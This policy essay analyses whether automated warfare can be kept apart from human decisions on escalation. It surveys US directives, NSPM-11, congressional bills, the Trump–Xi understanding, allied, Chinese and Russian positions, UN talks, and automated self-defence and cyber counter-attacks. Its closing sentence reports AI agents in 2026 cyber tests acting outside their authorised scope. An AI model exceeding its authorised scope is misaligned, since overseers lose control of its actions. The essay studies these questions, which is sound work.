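The standing rules place some restraints on self-defence. Under the principle they call de-escalation, forces should warn whoever is threatening them and allow a chance to withdraw, when time and circumstances permit. The response may be more intense than the attack, but its nature, duration and scope should not exceed what is needed to deal with the threat. Navies built automatic modes, however, for engagements that leave almost no time for de-escalation.

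Senior authorities make more of the decisions that go beyond self-defence. An authority that is senior enough can declare a force hostile, and troops may then attack its members for belonging to it, without waiting for a hostile act. If autonomous weapons were in use, one such declaration could change the permitted targets of every machine in a theatre. Only the president or the secretary of defense can authorise American forces to defend foreign forces or other foreign nationals and property. Commanders can also request or impose supplemental measures that allow or restrict particular weapons, areas or targets. Some of these measures need approval from the secretary or from a combatant commander, the four-star officer in charge of a theatre.

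These measures are the closest thing in American practice to a list of reserved decisions. A combatant commander could forbid drones to fly within 20 km of a border, or require his own approval for the first strike on a new type of target. But the standing rules are generally permissive. A commander carrying out an assigned mission may use any lawful weapon or tactic that no one has restricted or made subject to prior approval. The rules are therefore likely to permit an escalatory act that nobody anticipated. A weapon that only checks its limits will carry out such an act even where a human commander might hold back.

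### The nuclear exception

The United States reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president alone. The president may consult advisers but needs nobody's agreement. After the president confirms his identity with a code, military staff transmit the order and crews carry it out.

Official statements on AI's role in this process differ in scope. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. Section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2025, which Congress passed in December 2024, put a narrower commitment into law. It declares as American policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision on nuclear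 weapons. As a statement of policy, it creates no penalty and no procedure for checking compliance. It also protects the execution of the president's order more clearly than the information behind it, so a president could comply with section 1638 and still launch because warning software had mistaken a test flight for an attack.

The nuclear rule also covers only the use of nuclear weapons, the most extreme step in a possible escalation. If a conventionally armed drone destroys a radar that the other side uses to warn of nuclear attack, the strike breaks no American nuclear rule, but the other side may still put its missiles on alert.

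### The president and Congress

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and to raise and fund the armed forces, and makes the president their commander-in-chief. Presidents of both parties have ordered limited attacks without a vote in Congress. Justice Department lawyers have defended such attacks when they serve an important national interest and their expected nature, scope and duration fall short of a war in the constitutional sense.

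Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973 to regain some control over the use of military force. A president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are imminent. He must then withdraw them after 60 days, with up to 30 more for a safe withdrawal, unless Congress authorises the operation or extends the deadline. A president must also report a substantial enlargement of combat-equipped forces already in a foreign country, even if nobody has fired. This requirement is one of the few in American law that treat something like escalation as a separate event.

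These tests depend heavily on how many American troops are involved and how much danger they face. During the Libya campaign of 2011, the Obama administration argued that the operation did not amount to "hostilities" under the Resolution. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, cited its limited mission and means, the low exposure of American troops and the low risk of escalation. Autonomous weapons would reduce the exposure of troops much further but might not reduce the risk of escalation. A campaign by uncrewed ships and aircraft could be less likely to count as "hostilities" than the same campaign with crews, although the government under attack might see little difference.

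The reporting rule also doesn't help with the first shot in the strait, because the president's report could arrive up to two days later. Congress has its best chance to influence such a shot years earlier, when it decides which weapons the armed forces can buy and on what conditions.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, orders the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The update is meant to make the Pentagon adopt AI deliberately and adopt only systems that respect "the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, which supports the idea that authority stays with people.

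Other parts of the memorandum point towards faster delegation. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", in line with a January 2026 Pentagon memo that called for an "AI-first" force. It requires AI to be controllable, but defines that as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Someone could meet that definition by correcting the software after it has fired. The 2023 directive defines operator supervision more strictly, requiring that a person be able to intervene before unacceptable damage occurs.

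The memorandum also rescinded the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024 and its associated guidance. A framework issued alongside that earlier memorandum had forbidden agencies to use AI to remove the human from actions critical to informing and executing presidential decisions on nuclear use. That prohibition was the broadest written commitment to keeping a human involved in preparing the information behind a nuclear decision, and it appears that it no longer binds agencies. The public text of the new memorandum has no equivalent, though a classified annex that President Trump also ordered may contain one, and section 1638 remains law.

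A week after the memorandum, the Arizona senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would prevent a hasty rewrite from causing accidents. He suggested that an adversary could deliberately trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting friendly troops or civilians, so that an ally would restrict American bases or overflights. This concern is serious because an enemy could cause an incident that neither the operator nor the weapon's designers intended. But Gallego's six questions all concern friendly fire, civilian harm, manipulation or relations with allies, and he does not ask how an opponent might respond to an engagement that went to plan.

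Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the rewrite because the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons. He is probably right that commanders don't want drones that attack their own side. Reliability helps less with escalation, because a reliable drone will also carry out a badly chosen order.

In late July, Just Security described the update as still pending. The deadline passed on 3 September. As of early December 2026, the 2023 directive appears to be the latest public version, although the Pentagon may have issued a new one internally.

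### The proposals in Congress

The most detailed proposal is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence act, the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and, as Liang reports, try to clarify what the phrase means. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its use of force, and take manual control if its autonomous functions failed. The weapon would have to record how it selected targets. The draft would also put the existing senior review into statute and create a central record of failures and near misses.

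The committee's draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI and, according to Breaking Defense (2026), would have it prepare to deploy AI agents "at scale and speed". The draft also contains one absolute ban directly relevant to escalation, which would forbid the use of AI for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This would be much firmer than section 1638. But the ban covers only the decision itself, and the committee left out a separate proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI from nuclear targeting, so AI could still help choose the targets in the options that a president sees.

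The House committee's version would instruct the Pentagon to update its own directive and consider many of the same issues, with fewer specific requirements and more deference to the department. The choice between the two versions affects how long the limits would last, because a president can order the Pentagon to rewrite a directive, as Trump did in June 2026, but changing a statute takes another act of Congress.

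The committee drew substantial parts of its text from the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Mark Kelly introduced on 4 June. The bill would require the Pentagon's chief weapons tester to certify any weapon that can select and engage targets without human supervision. A separate team would first try to jam, deceive and manipulate the weapon, and the tester would have to test it again after a significant software update or a change in its operating environment.

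The bill's wording still gives designers a good deal of freedom. It requires supervision, intervention and manual control only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". If a company designs a drone to work without a radio link, that design becomes a reason not to require that anyone be able to call it back. The bill also defines the use of force as kinetic, which leaves out jamming and cyber attacks. A closing clause protects systems that intercept incoming threats, as long as human supervision remains part of the design.

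The incident record may be the most useful part of Kelly's bill for understanding escalation. Commanders would have to report cases in which a system selected a target contrary to their intent or the rules of engagement, even if it never fired. Over several years, these reports could show how often machines come close to firing a shot that nobody wanted. Anyone claiming that automated fighting can be kept separate from decisions on escalation badly needs such evidence, and armed forces rarely publish it. The bill would send the record to Congress in classified briefings, so outsiders might not see it.

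Two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Tom Barrett, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026) on 17 July. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* described its purpose as ensuring that people make the final decision when the military uses lethal force. The bill's text is weaker, requiring "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any decision to use an autonomous or AI-enabled system for an intentionally lethal purpose. Oversight alone would be enough, so an officer could launch a swarm and watch it work. For five years, operators would also have to check each target against a source not produced exclusively by AI. That would slow some attacks, and the Pentagon would have to tell Congress how far the rules had delayed or prevented the use of force.

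The bill exempts missile defence and other systems designed to stop missiles, munitions or "other weapons" used against the United States or its forces. Without such an exemption, ships could not defend themselves against a fast attack. But the exemption depends partly on what a system is designed to do, so an air-defence system built to stop missiles might arguably remain exempt when its software fires at a crewed aircraft. The requirement is also limited to lethal purposes, although an opponent may regard destroying an uncrewed aircraft or blinding a radar as a grave escalation even if nobody dies. Kelly's bill covers more because its definition of force includes non-lethal kinetic attacks, so it would apply to destroying the aircraft but not to blinding the radar by jamming.

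None of this had become law by early December 2026. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. A vote to open debate in the Senate had failed a week earlier, and committee staff were negotiating a compromise in mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* still reported doubts that the act would support the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command. Both bills expire if Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027. Jack Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee in the new Congress. His proposal with Senator Chris Coons was the basis for that committee's autonomy provisions, so the stricter text may well return.

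### Whether the Pentagon follows its own rules

On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a report on how the Pentagon develops military AI. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, GAO auditors surveyed officials on 10 of more than 300 projects, including tools that identify targets and support tactical decisions. Officials on four of the projects said the project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. Officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

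Ten projects are too few to describe the whole department, and some were at an early stage. The principles come from a 2021 memo and are not binding orders, and the survey did not test compliance with Directive 3000.09 as a whole. But that directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's responsible AI strategy, and its safeguards rely on monitoring after a weapon enters service. Without monitoring, a change in a targeting system's behaviour will go unnoticed until the system does something wrong.

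Staffing is a more basic problem. The office that helps to teach the principles had permission to hire 10 people in 2023 but had filled three of the posts by February 2026. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendation to address the shortage but had not acted on it by 22 October. Both the Senate committee and Kelly would give more work to the chief weapons tester's office, but Liang reports that it faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. Even if Congress passed the strictest of these bills, the offices responsible for testing and monitoring could still have too few people to do the work.

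## How other states and international agreements draw the line

On 20 November 2026, the day after President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen, China, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the two sides agree that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This is close to the claim that fighting can be automated while people decide on escalation. The two countries' 2024 statement on human control covered only nuclear weapons, so if Bessent's account is accurate, they have now extended the idea to conventional war.

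### What is public about the understanding

Bessent described the agreement in more than one way. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that people should always have a part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that the technology should not act by itself in "major military actions". SI is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Taken literally, these are different rules. The first would require a person's involvement even when a ship's gun fires automatically at an incoming missile. The second, read as a rule about launching major operations, would exempt the gun and require a person only at the start of an operation, which is roughly what the separation claim needs.

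Trump was vaguer, telling NBC on 19 November that he and Xi both thought it would be good to have at least minimal limits on AI. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to a Hong Kong news report, 張 (2026), *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. At a White House press conference, he said the two countries would introduce certain safety measures together, the Russian newspaper AiF reported in *Трамп и Си условились, что ИИ нельзя пускать на самотек*.

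The Chinese account is narrower. In the state news agency Xinhua's summary of the meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to prevent AI security risks and to keep AI under human control at all times. The summary does not mention military operations, and it presents the statement as Xi's view, not as something the presidents agreed. This does not contradict Bessent, since governments often leave things out of such summaries. But the Chinese military's news site carried the same text, and a Chinese officer who read only that account would not learn that his country had accepted any limit on how it starts operations.

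Neither government has publicly defined "major" or "involved". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. According to Fakti.bg's *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military AI*, Bessent also left unclear whether the two sides had agreed on a written mechanism or a timetable for further talks. They could settle such questions in the AI dialogue that Bessent has worked on with the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the dialogue is meant to let each side notify the other of AI-related threats.

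### Three cases

Suppose a drone finds and destroys a fuel lorry in the third year of a war. Hardly anyone would call that a major operation, and people launched the campaign the strike belongs to, so the wording allows the drone to act alone. If the same drone finds the enemy's army headquarters instead, the strike is just as small, but killing the enemy's senior general could change the course of the war. Whether that strike counts as major depends on whether "major" refers to the size of the force or the importance of the target.

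Missile interception looks like an easier case. Shooting down a missile aimed at a ship is not a major operation, and a sailor has switched the gun to automatic. Both navies have such guns, so neither president is likely to have meant to ban them, whatever Bessent's broadest wording implies. A shore battery that fires at 80 missiles in ten minutes is a less clear case. That is a large action by most measures, but requiring approval for each shot would defeat the battery's purpose. The wording probably permits it if "involved" includes the officer who turned the battery on that morning.

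The hardest case is a first strike on a radar. Israel's Harpy, a drone that China bought in the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects a radar signal and then dives into the source. Suppose one side launches a Harpy during a crisis, before anyone has fired, and it destroys an air-defence radar on the other side's coast. The operation is minor in size, since it takes one drone and may kill nobody, but its likely consequences are major. It could be the first shot of a war, and the radar's owner may expect bombers to follow, because air campaigns often begin with attacks on radars. A person launched the drone, so a human was "involved" even if nobody chose that radar.

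On a strict reading, the wording clearly forbids only a machine starting a large offensive entirely by itself, and neither government has said it wants such a machine. At present, an American and a Chinese commander could both comply with the understanding while disagreeing about all the difficult cases. It could still become useful if officials agree on what it covers.

### Why a nuclear line is easier to state

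Biden and Xi avoided most of these difficulties when they met in Lima in November 2024. They affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this statement in their own summaries, so it is better corroborated than Bessent's account has been so far. The presidents also called for prudent and responsible development of military AI, but set no limit on what machines may do in conventional war.

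Nuclear warheads are distinct objects, so no officer has to judge whether a planned attack counts as nuclear. States guard them closely, and few people can release them. Both sides also recognize the same threshold. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and every government would treat the next use as an extraordinary step, whereas two governments can easily disagree about the meaning of a destroyed radar. Finally, keeping nuclear weapons under human control has little military disadvantage. A state with missiles hidden in submarines can usually wait for its leader to decide, and a ship's crew does not need a nuclear weapon to stop a missile seconds away.

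That last advantage depends on how states arm themselves. In the 1950s American forces had nuclear weapons for shooting down bombers, and President Eisenhower authorized commanders in advance to use them. Waiting for a president's decision could have meant losing the cities those weapons defended. The United States found it easier to keep the decision with the president after it retired those weapons.

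The word "major" doesn't identify a specific act or target, and the two sides may not see the same threshold. The governments could replace it with a list: the first shot at each other's forces, any strike on the other's homeland, any attack on satellites or missile-warning radars. A list would be far easier to turn into orders but harder to negotiate. China regards Taiwan as its own territory, so the two sides would immediately disagree about whether an attack on the island counted as a strike on China's homeland.

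The nuclear line is clear partly because it is narrow. Like the American nuclear rules, it places no limit on conventional fighting, and it does not cover warning software. A state could keep the 2024 promise and still let machines conduct the conventional fighting that leads to a nuclear decision.

### China's diplomats and its military writers

China's published position sorts autonomous weapons by what they do and how far people can control them. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks in Geneva, China listed five features of lethal autonomous weapons: they are lethal, no human intervenes or controls them at any stage of the task, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill regardless of conditions and targets, and they learn in ways that go beyond what people expected. China's 2022 paper called weapons with these features unacceptable. It treated other autonomous weapons as acceptable if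 they stay under human control, can be suspended at any time and can comply with the law of war.

If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, the ban covers almost nothing an army would want, because an army gains little from a weapon that it can't stop and that attacks regardless of target. Many real designs also seem to fall between the two categories. The western army's drones in the disputed valley keep working when jamming cuts their radio link, so for part of the night nobody can suspend them. But they attack only tracked vehicles inside a marked box, so they are not indiscriminate.

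In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China asked states, especially large powers, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, and warned against worsening strategic misjudgements and escalating conflicts. This appeal is broader than anything in the American directive on autonomous weapons, but it includes no rule about which decisions machines may make.

Officers in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) write of "intelligentized" war, in which AI would shape fighting as computer networks do now. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), the American analyst Elsa Kania described PLA thinkers who expect machines to take over more decisions as combat becomes too fast for human minds. Other Chinese military writers insist that people remain the decisive factor in war and that commanders must keep the most important decisions. The two views are compatible if machines make the fast decisions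 and people make the large ones, which is roughly the claim that fighting can be automated while people control escalation.

China's Communist Party has its own reason to want people in charge at the top, because the PLA belongs to the party and the party does not share command of it. In June 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at a PLA college had built an artificial commander that makes the highest-level decisions in simulated wars. They confine it to the laboratory, which the newspaper attributed to the party's rule over the armed forces. That rule makes it unlikely that Beijing would knowingly let software start a war. It is less of a guide to what might happen lower in the chain of command, where a patrol boat's automatic defences could fire before any party official heard about it.

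These writers do not set policy. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University found in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) that many Chinese defence experts doubted the PLA had the data, networks and trustworthy systems it would need. China's diplomatic papers draw the line based on the weapon and human control over it, while some of its officers draw it by level of command, and no published document combines the two.

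### Britain, France and NATO

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the 2022 AI policy of Britain's Ministry of Defence, rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Like "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the American directive, the phrase lets the amount of control vary with the weapon and its use. Setting a drone's limits before launch may count as involvement. The policy draws the line by the degree of human control, and does not require more control when an engagement could widen a war.

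An older British doctrine, from 2017, set a much higher standard, calling a system autonomous only if it could understand the higher-level intent behind its orders and choose its own course of action to achieve it. No weapon in service met that standard, not even those that can choose their own targets, so a promise not to build autonomous weapons did not require Britain to give up any weapon it had. But the definition did identify the ability that mission command relies on, which nobody has yet shown a machine to have.

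France decides which autonomous weapons are acceptable by whether they stay under the chain of command. In 2021 the defence ministry's ethics committee distinguished fully autonomous lethal weapons, which France rejects, from weapons with some autonomous functions. It defined the first kind as weapons that can change their own operating rules, especially on engaging targets, and act without any commander assessing the situation. A partly autonomous weapon may find and attack targets once a commander has assessed the situation and taken responsibility.

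The French rule comes closer to reserving decisions for people than the British policy does. A French drone may not expand its own area of operation or list of targets, even if doing so would be useful. But the commander can still expand the area the next morning. The rule also depends heavily on when the commander assesses the situation. If a ceasefire begins an hour later and the drone has no radio link, its attack will be based on an outdated assessment.

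NATO's AI strategy, which allies adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, sets principles for all military uses of AI. Under the most relevant one, "governability", systems should allow appropriate human-machine interaction, and people should be able to switch them off if they behave in unintended ways. Like much of American policy, this principle deals with malfunctions, so a system that alarmed Moscow while working as intended would not violate it.

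Under the 1949 North Atlantic Treaty, NATO's member governments make the alliance's largest decision, how to treat an attack on one of them, by consensus. No software could complete that procedure for 32 governments. But a single ally's ship can defend itself without waiting for them, so a war might already have begun by the time they debate it.

The British and French positions on nuclear weapons are firmer. In 2022 both countries made the same promise as the Biden administration. That promise covers the information behind a nuclear decision as well as its execution, so it goes further than what Biden and Xi later agreed.

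### Russia

Russia accepts that people should control autonomous weapons but wants each state to decide how. In its papers for the Geneva talks, it has argued that existing law is enough and that a state can exercise control by making a system reliable, by limiting its targets, area and time of operation, or by being able to step in and stop it. This standard is so flexible that a Russian drone that hunts for targets for hours without a radio link could meet it if someone had set the drone's area of operation in advance.

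Russian diplomats reasonably argue that no single form of control suits every weapon, and American and British policies rest on the same idea. But when each state applies a rule by its own standard, its neighbours have little to rely on. Russia also does not appear to have made a public promise on nuclear use like that of Britain, France and the United States, although this does not show that it would let a machine launch nuclear weapons.

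### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, the group of government experts leading the discussions adopted its final report by consensus, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). The report contains possible elements of a future agreement but leaves the agreement's legal form open. According to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners wanted the next step to be a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

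In October, 163 states at the UN General Assembly backed a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026). China did not vote against it. But the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can block a proposal.

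The member states met from 16 November but had to cancel several formal meetings that week because Russia objected to the procedure. After negotiating until past four in the morning on 21 November, they agreed to work for two more years towards an accord in 2028. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, and the agreed text leaves open whether the accord will be binding. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to Russia's opposition. The chair, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, called the outcome a concrete result. That is fair insofar as the talks now have a date and an agreed set of elements, which they lacked for most of their history.

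Even a binding treaty would address escalation only indirectly. Negotiators define the weapons as ones that select and engage targets without human intervention, and discuss how people can use them while distinguishing soldiers from civilians and limiting civilian harm. The experts' 2023 report, for example, said states should, where necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of a weapon's operation. The orders for the drones in the valley contained nearly the same limits. Such limits could help prevent escalation, but a state that protected civilians would satisfy them even if it had not considered how its neighbour would react. A Harpy that destroyed a coastal radar in peacetime could meet all these requirements, because it would hit a military object and harm no civilians.

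*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) notes that the person operating an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. In Geneva, the debate about this is mainly over civilians and accountability. The problem is at least as serious for escalation, because the weapon could strike after a ceasefire or across a border.

### UN resolutions on AI in nuclear command

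The UN General Assembly did not adopt its first resolution on military AI as a whole until December 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). A year later, Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons until they have eliminated the weapons. This is the broadest of the nuclear limits because it covers the sensors and software that report an attack as well as the final decision to fire.

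States with nuclear weapons did not support the measure. The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions, according to a United Nations record. The opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) found that none of the nuclear weapon states voted in favour, which means that China abstained.

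The United States, Britain and France voted against a demand for human control of nuclear weapons that resembles their own promise of 2022. They may object more to UN supervision of their forces than to human control. Speaking on another resolution about military AI, the American delegation warned of "creating a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The resolution they voted against also ties its demand to the elimination of nuclear weapons, which none of these governments plans soon. The vote is poor evidence that they want machines to launch nuclear weapons, but it does show that they prefer a promise they can interpret and withdraw themselves.

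States without nuclear weapons continue to call for human control over them. In early December 2026, the 75 countries committed to abolishing the weapons made this appeal to all nuclear-armed states, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). India, which has nuclear weapons, told a General Assembly committee in October that people should make any decision to use them. Other delegates in that debate said fast algorithms raise the risk of accidental escalation, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

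### Where escalation appears

States often mention escalation in speeches but seldom write rules about it. The General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023, expressed concern that such weapons could lower the threshold for conflict, and China's 2021 paper warned of escalation in general terms. Neither text specifies which acts commanders should reserve for people. The nuclear promises do reserve a decision for people, but they define it by the weapon and cover only the most extreme step. Of these lines, only the Trump–Xi understanding depends on how important an operation is, which makes it the closest to a rule on escalation but also the hardest to apply.

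One practical reason for the gap is that escalatory acts vary with the situation and the opponent, so a general treaty can't list them, whereas lawyers can describe a lawful target in words that hold for every country and every war. Two rivals could list some escalatory acts for each other, but the United States and China have not published such a list.

| Text or state | What the line follows | What it leaves open |
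|---|---|---|
| Trump–Xi understanding, 2026, as Bessent described it | The size or importance of an operation, and human involvement | What "major" and "involved" mean, and whether China describes the agreement in the same way |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The weapon: nuclear use only | Warning software, and every conventional step towards nuclear use |
| China's papers on autonomous weapons | Features of the weapon and human control | Weapons that people cannot always stop but that choose targets carefully |
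| Britain | Degree of human control, varying with context | How much control a dangerous moment requires |
| France | Whether a weapon stays within rules that a commander has set | Commanders who loosen the rules, and assessments that go out of date |
| NATO | Human control and the ability to switch a system off | Systems that work as intended and still provoke an opponent |
| Russia | Human control, in a form each state chooses | Almost any design, if the state calls it controlled |
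| UN talks on autonomous weapons | The weapon's functions, human control and lawful targets | Lawful strikes that start or widen a war, and whether the 2028 accord will be binding |
| UN resolution 80/23 | The weapon: all nuclear command systems | Compliance by nuclear-armed states, and conventional escalation |

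## Automated self-defence and the first shot

None of these rules and agreements would stop a ship's gun from firing at an incoming missile, and hardly any government wants them to. This makes self-defence the hardest test of the first condition, that the limits given to machines cover the acts that matter. A navy that forbade its ships to shoot back would lose ships, a more serious loss than the opportunities an army misses by forbidding its drones to attack without permission. Every list of reserved acts therefore needs an exception for self-defence, and a machine that can use the exception without human approval could carry out its state's first use of force.

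The self-defence exception is wider than it sounds, because American commanders may fire at someone who shows hostile intent before any attack has begun. A machine can measure whether it has crossed a river, but to follow an order to fire only in self-defence, it must judge what another person is about to do.

### From a radar echo to a dead pilot

In the strait, the ship's radar first receives an echo. Software joins successive echoes into a track with a position, height, speed and heading. Even at this stage, the software can create a track where there is no aircraft or swap the labels of two tracks that cross.

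Next, the software classifies the track. It compares the object's speed and height with those of known aircraft and missiles, and sends a coded question that friendly and civilian transponders should answer. A correct answer is good evidence that the aircraft is harmless, but a transponder may be broken or switched off, so silence is poor evidence that the aircraft is hostile.

Software that correctly identifies a fighter from the far shore still has to establish whether the pilot means to attack, and no sensor measures that. Engineers must substitute something measurable, perhaps a descent towards the ship that continues inside 20 km after two radio warnings. But a pilot who wants to frighten the crew can fly the same path as one who wants to sink the ship until the moment of releasing a weapon, and better radar won't distinguish them. Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning,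 Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, describe the same difficulty with states, which sometimes posture without planning to attack. Their example is Iraq's troop movements towards the Kuwaiti border in the 1990s.

Engineers can move the firing threshold, but reducing one kind of error increases the other. A system that fires at 30 km will kill more pilots who were bluffing, while one that waits until 5 km will let more attackers shoot first. Once the interceptor hits, the ship's state has used force on the basis of a computer's classification, and the other government will ask what right that state had to do so.

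### Defending a ship and defending a country

A captain who fires to protect the ship is acting in unit self-defence, and may have only seconds to do it. National self-defence is a state's right under Article 51 of the UN Charter to use force "if an armed attack occurs". A head of government usually decides how to exercise that right, which might mean bombing the airfield an attacking fighter came from. The claim that automated fighting can be kept separate from decisions on escalation would be stronger if machines could defend units while people decided about national self-defence.

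The opponent doesn't have to accept that division. As Roscini explains in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* (2026), the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that an armed attack is a use of force serious in its scale and effects. The United States defines it more broadly, as any illegal use of force. In 2003 the court said it did not exclude the possibility that mining a single warship could be enough. So the far shore's government might claim a right of national self-defence because of one destroyed fighter, even though the captain meant only to protect the ship.

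A state's right to use force in self-defence also depends on timing. While an attack is under way, a state may clearly use force to stop it. Once the attack is over, the state may still act to prevent the next attack in a series, but if no more are foreseeable, a reply is an unlawful reprisal. Before an attack, many scholars accept force against an imminent threat, though this remains disputed, and a merely possible threat gives no right to use force. A coastal battery that automatically fired back at a launcher after the missile had landed would therefore need a forecast of whether more missiles were coming.

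Force used in self-defence must also be necessary, meaning the state has no reasonable alternative, and proportionate to the purpose of self-defence. Roscini thinks programmers would find it very hard to turn such abstract, context-dependent rules into code. But the rules are easy to apply to a missile ten seconds from the ship, because the crew has no alternative and destroying the missile is about the mildest response that would work. Whether a raid on the airfield is necessary and proportionate depends on diplomacy and on what the other government plans next. The law therefore supports automating the interception fairly well, but offers very little support for automating the raid.

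Suppose now that the fighter was on a routine patrol and the system made a mistake. Buchan reports in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (2026) that most commentators think a state breaches the Charter's ban on force only if it acted intentionally. Those who go into detail usually require an intention to use force against the particular state that was hit. On that view, if the ship's system aimed at the far shore's fighter and hit a third country's patrol plane, the ship's state would not have breached the ban as regards the third country. Buchan rejects this and argues for objective responsibility, under which a state can breach the ban without intending the result.

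Ashley Deeks, who co-wrote the 2018 article, has since taken a position between these two. In a policy brief in Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, she concludes that such errors will probably be unlawful unless the state made an honest and objectively reasonable mistake or has another recognised excuse. Much would then depend on how well the state had tested the system and protected it from hackers. Buchan's rule gives governments a stronger reason to be careful, but Deeks's is probably closer to what they would accept, since the United States defended its own mistake in 1988 in similar terms. Neither rule gives the dead pilot's government much reason to hold back, because a missile does the same damage whether or not a person chose the target.

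### Counter-attacks and cyber defence

Deeks and colleagues expect machine learning to extend automation well beyond today's fixed defences, to systems that could launch counter-attacks and draw on the resources of an entire armed force. For example, an underwater vehicle that detected a torpedo might pass the attacker's position to a distant missile ship, which would fire without anyone's approval. This would no longer be unit self-defence in any ordinary sense.

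They think this is most likely in cyber operations. Most cyber defences only block traffic or disconnect the system under attack, but a state could also program them to counter-attack the computers responsible. The program would first have to work out whether the intrusion was an armed attack, a lesser use of force or some other unlawful interference. It would then have to choose a necessary and proportionate response that the law allows for that category. Software can detect many intrusions because they leave recognisable patterns. Judging whether one state is attacking another is harder, partly because there have been too few recognised armed attacks since 1945 to provide much training data. A government would also build its own view of the law into the program, so software built for a state that readily uses force would readily use force too.

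If a program automatically strikes back at cyberattacks, an attacker could exploit it by taking over computers in a third country, perhaps ones that run a power station, and attacking from there. The victim's automatic reply would damage the power station and might start a war between two states that had no quarrel. South Korea needed weeks to attribute the sinking of one of its warships in 2010 to North Korea. A program that replies in milliseconds can identify the machine that sent the traffic, but it can't reliably identify the government behind it.

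Deeks and colleagues recommend that an automatic reply have the smallest effect that will halt the attack, and that the system alert people immediately. They would leave any further response to political and military leaders. This is a sensible, small-scale version of the separation claim, because a small set of permitted replies is easier to predict and test. But it requires software that stays within its limits, and AI agents in cyber tests in 2026 acted outside their authorised scope.

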